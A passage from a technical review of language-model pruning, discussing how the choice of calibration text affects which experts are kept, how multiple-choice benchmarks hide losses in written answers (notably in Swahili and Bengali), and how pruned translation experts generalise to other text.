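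In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), switching calibration texts changed about a quarter of the selected experts but shifted final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. After pruning, the model learned from the original by distillation, which could have made up for a poor choice of experts.

### What multiple-choice scores hide

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a pruned model may favour one answer regardless of the question. After Ali and colleagues removed half of Moonlight's experts, it answered "A" to 93% of MMLU's questions. Correcting for its preference among the letters raised one version's accuracy from 28.7% to 37.7%. GPT-2's results on HANS had the same problem.

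The opposite error, a good score that hides a failure, may matter more in practice. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked pruned models the same questions in two ways. The model either wrote the answer itself or was given four options, and the option it rated most probable counted as its answer. They used Wanda, calibrated on English web text, to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, and asked 200 questions about short passages in each of nine languages.

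Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili, so testing the pruned model only in English would reveal almost no damage. The calibration text may not be the only cause, because Swahili is probably also much rarer than English in Qwen3's training data. But calibrating on several languages did recover part of the loss.

Multiple choice hid most of the damage. Averaged over the nine languages, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8% on multiple choice, but from 46.9% to 37.8% on written answers to a smaller set of the same questions. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the full model had answered correctly in both formats. The pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Making the wrong options look more like the right one changed little.

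In many of these cases, pruning had made the right answer slightly less likely without removing it. The first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth, and the model writes only the top-ranked token. When Wen and colleagues randomly sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions with the full model and 56.3% with the pruned one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

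The same may be true of the BERT subnetworks that fail on HANS, whose label probabilities Bhaskar and colleagues did not report.

In the smaller Qwen3 models, however, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy on written answers, so pruning seems to have removed some answers altogether. Multilingual calibration improved both kinds of score but left them about 44 points apart, so it did not make multiple choice a better guide to how well the model writes answers.

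### Translation experts that hold up on other text

The best evidence that calibrated pruning can generalise comes from translation. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) used sentences from one collection, FLoRes, to choose which experts to keep for German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They ranked experts by the average weight the router gave them during translation. They kept more experts in layers where routing for the language differed most from routing for English, and did no retraining at first.

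With half its experts removed, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS lost little on new FLoRes sentences or on a separate benchmark, WMT24++. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, and malformed answers count as 0:

| Experts removed | FLoRes | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| 50% | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| 62.5% | 0.896 | 0.771 |
| 68.75% | 0.859 | 0.734 |

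These are averages over five languages, three of which (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not used to choose the experts. The loss on WMT24++ is slightly larger at every level, but the two curves fall together. Quality on specialised texts, including European law, song lyrics and technical writing, also declined much as it did on FLoRes. Random choices of experts did much worse, so the selection mattered. These tests also required the pruned model to write its answers, unlike multiple-choice tests.

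This is probably because translation needs many of the same experts whatever the text or language. When three quarters of the experts were removed, the sets kept for two different languages had about 60% of their combined experts in common. Calibrating on one collection then shows fairly well which experts the others need. GSM8K evidently needs experts that general web text seldom uses.

The shift in this study resembles the one from familiar to new genres in MNLI, where pruned RoBERTa models also lost little. Law and song lyrics differ from FLoRes in vocabulary and style, but these tests, unlike HANS, were not designed to make a shortcut fail. A set of sentences whose most obvious translation is wrong would be closer to HANS. Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so it is also unknown how well the pruned models still perform other tasks.
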